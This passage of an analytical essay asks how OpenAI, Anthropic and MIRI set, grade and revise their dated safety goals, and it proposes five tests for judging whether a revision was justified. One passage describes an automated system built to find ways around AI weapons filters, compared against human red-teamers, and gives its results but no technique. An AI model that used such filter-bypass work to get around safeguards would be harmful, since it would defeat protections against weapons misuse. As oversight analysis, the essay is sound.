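Most updates should be small, because evidence strong enough to justify a large one is rare. Suppose the developer gives its agents a 70% chance of reaching the target on day-long tasks, which is odds of 7 to 3. It then sees a good test result that is 1.5 times as likely if the agents will reach the target as if they won't. The odds become 10.5 to 3, or about 78%. To go from 30% to 70% in one step, the developer would need evidence more than five times as likely if the agents will reach the target as if they won't.

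Half of the tournament's questions closed within 81 days, and forecasters could see their scores. Strategic assumptions about AI, however, can take years to resolve. A developer could approximate the tournament's conditions by dividing a long-term assumption into questions that it can settle every three months. For example, to test the assumption that agents will do most research by 2029, it might ask whether agents will succeed at 45% of day-long tasks by the end of March.

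### OpenAI's dated goals

When a company publishes a goal with a date, it gives outsiders part of a decision record. How much they can learn from it depends on who defines success and who checks whether the company achieved it.

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. OpenAI defined success itself, but its definition included convincing the machine learning and safety communities that the problem was solved, so people outside the company would help judge whether it had succeeded.

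OpenAI also promised the team 20% of the computing capacity it had secured by then. That amount was fixed, so it would become a smaller share of the company's compute if OpenAI kept growing, though many people took the promise to mean a fifth of the company's compute. If OpenAI had 100 units in July 2023, it had promised the team 20. If its capacity then tripled every year, it would have 900 units by July 2025, and 20 units would be about 2% of that.

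OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it, when both leaders left. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported, from unnamed sources, that the team never received its 20%. OpenAI said it would spread the work across its other research groups, which could be a reasonable way to organise it. But the four-year deadline does not arrive until July 2027, and the team that was supposed to meet it no longer exists. The compute promise would have been the easiest part for outsiders to audit, but OpenAI published no account of how much it had delivered.

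In October 2025 Altman announced two new goals, an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He said that OpenAI might totally fail. On 6 September 2026 the company said that, by its own measurements, it had met the first goal. It described the intern as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

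OpenAI set this goal, defined it and judged whether it had been met. Its claim to have met the goal is plausible, because human interns also need help. But the 2025 announcement included neither a test nor a success rate, and by OpenAI's own autumn figures, its agents succeed at only 35% of tasks that take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI missed the goal if an AI intern has to finish such tasks most of the time, but may have reached it months earlier if the intern only has to save researchers time.

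OpenAI could still do better with the second goal by publishing a definition now. For example, the definition could require the system to complete half of 40 projects that would each take a research team three months. OpenAI could keep the projects secret from the system's developers and ask outside researchers to judge the results. METR already has access to OpenAI's internal models and could supervise.

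### The grades on Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic has published more of its reviews than OpenAI has. When it dropped its pause pledge, it set dated goals, which it called "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and promised to grade its progress openly. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) logs every change, including the correction of a mistyped date. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) gives the old wording and the grades. The table covers every goal that the company had closed by 19 October.

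| Goal | Target date | Anthropic's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Write a report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Completed on 29 March |
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Completed by 2 April |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Completed by 8 July |
| Study what working under extreme security would require | 15 May, later moved to 30 September 2026 | "Broadly achieved", though with little work on physical security |
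| Build a way to verify which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Broadly achieved in full |
| Check systematically that Claude's training and behaviour match its constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October without a pass or fail |
| Find ways around its own weapons filters better than outside testers do | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 |

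The last goal has the most convincing grade, because Anthropic chose the test in February, before running it. The test compared Anthropic's automated system with its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. The system attacked three generations of filters with eight questions each. In all 24 cases it matched or beat the best human attempt, and it took one or two days, whereas the bounty had taken weeks or months.

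Even so, the measurement was narrower than the goal. Anthropic had aimed to match what all the participants could find together, but a system can beat the best single attempt on every question while missing weaknesses that other people found. The goal also covered chemical weapons, but the comparison used filters for biological ones.

The retired goal is harder to judge. Anthropic had planned to check a sample of its training data for conflicts with the constitution. The check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so Anthropic stopped doing it routinely. When it repeated the check later, it again found nothing. That is a good reason to drop a procedure. But Anthropic had also promised to test its safety arguments thoroughly, partly by trying its methods on deliberately misaligned models, and it admits doing less of this than it intended. In the Roadmap, Anthropic says it will try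 to avoid weakening goals just because it can't carry them out. It retired this goal as a whole, without saying which parts it had dropped for that reason.

Anthropic retired its only alignment goal 22 days before it declared, on 10 November, that its AI had reached the threshold for automated research. The timing matters because, according to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's policy commits it to pursue the relevant Roadmap goals once that threshold is met. Anthropic says it will publish more about what should replace the goal.

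Anthropic sets its own goals and grades its own progress. Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company has promised to make good arguments for its decisions and also decides which arguments are good. All full-time employees, the board and the trustees can read the unredacted Roadmap, which provides some internal check. Outside readers can see that Anthropic has changed a goal, but they usually can't verify that it has met one.

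A company can also grade itself honestly on goals that are nearly impossible to miss. For example, one of Anthropic's goals is to publish, by 15 January 2027, either a proposal for controlling the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided not to.

### MIRI's admission of failure

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded in 2000, aims to make the arrival of smarter-than-human AI go well. Its strategy has changed much more than this aim. For most of its history it worked on the mathematics of making such a system safe. In 2017 it began a new line of research and kept most of it private.

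In *2020 Updates and Strategy*, MIRI said that this effort had largely failed, because progress had been slow and its research leaders no longer had enough hope in it to continue. MIRI did not yet have a replacement. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, it said that alignment research across the whole field was very unlikely to succeed in time. It put policy and public communication ahead of research and began to seek an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people, partly because the public and officials had become much more willing to discuss the danger in 2023.

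MIRI's leaders defined success themselves and decided that they had failed. Judging their own work is less of a problem here, because an organisation that lives on donations has little to gain by telling donors that the research they paid for did not work. But outsiders couldn't check the verdict on private research, and MIRI had not said publicly how little progress would make it stop. MIRI could also change course more easily than OpenAI or Anthropic, because it had no customers to lose and no data centres to pay for. Even if MIRI was right that its old strategy had failed, that is not evidence that the new one will work.

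### Five tests of a revision

An outsider who wants to know whether a change was justified can ask five questions:

1. Did the organisation say beforehand what evidence would lead to the change?
2. Did it give its reasons before the change took effect?
3. Does the change cost it anything?
4. Did it loosen a rule just as the rule began to bind?
5. Can people still read the old text?

OpenAI could keep Altman's promise of openness about changes to its principles and still do badly on evidence, cost and timing.

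The table applies the tests to four changes.

| Test | OpenAI releases all of GPT-2, November 2019 | OpenAI shortens the mission on its tax form, published November 2025 | OpenAI cuts its compute plan, February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pause pledge, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence named beforehand | Partly. It would watch for misuse, but did not say how much would matter | No | No | Partly. The old policy allowed for reckless rivals, but not for unclear tests or slow governments |
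| Reasons given first | Yes, in August | No, only after criticism | To investors | On the day the change took effect |
| Cost to the organisation | Very little | None that is visible | Less capacity, but also lower bills | Some loss of trust, and a duty to publish risk reports |
| Rule loosened as it began to bind | No. The limit had applied for nine months | Yes, for the phrase about financial return | It was a plan, not a rule | Yes |
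| Old text still public | Yes | Yes, in the tax filings | Yes, in Altman's public statements | Yes, with a dated list of versions |

The shortened mission does worst on the tests, partly because OpenAI removed the words about financial return just after its restructuring. Yet this may be the least important of the four changes, because the company's public mission stayed the same. The tests measure how an organisation made a change, so a poor result doesn't show that the change was harmful.

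The compute plan shows a weakness in the cost test. OpenAI gave up capacity that Altman had said it needed, but it also avoided bills it might not have been able to pay. Outsiders would need to know how much demand the company expected to tell whether the change left it worse off overall.

Anthropic's pledge is the hardest case to judge. Anthropic said openly that it was restructuring the policy before its models reached the higher levels, where it might be unable to meet the requirements alone. The timing looks like an attempt to avoid the rule's consequences, but honest revisions often come at this point too, because a company learns the most about a rule when it is about to take effect. Suppose that 60% of honest companies that revise a rule do so at this point, compared with 90% of self-serving ones (both figures are invented). An observer who starts with even odds should then put the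 chance that the revision was self-serving at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%, which justifies suspicion but is too low to settle the question.

Anthropic could have made its case easier to judge by publishing the new policy 90 days before it took effect. Critics could then have challenged its reasons while the old promise still applied, and an independent reviewer could have estimated how long a pause the old policy would have required.

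Reviewers can also miss a gradual change if they apply the tests to only one revision at a time, so they should compare the newest text with the original as well as with the previous version.

The tests also can't detect a plan that should have changed but didn't. If Google DeepMind keeps postponing its work on goal drift, for example, there is no revision to examine. Only a review scheduled in advance would make someone ask whether the delay still makes sense.
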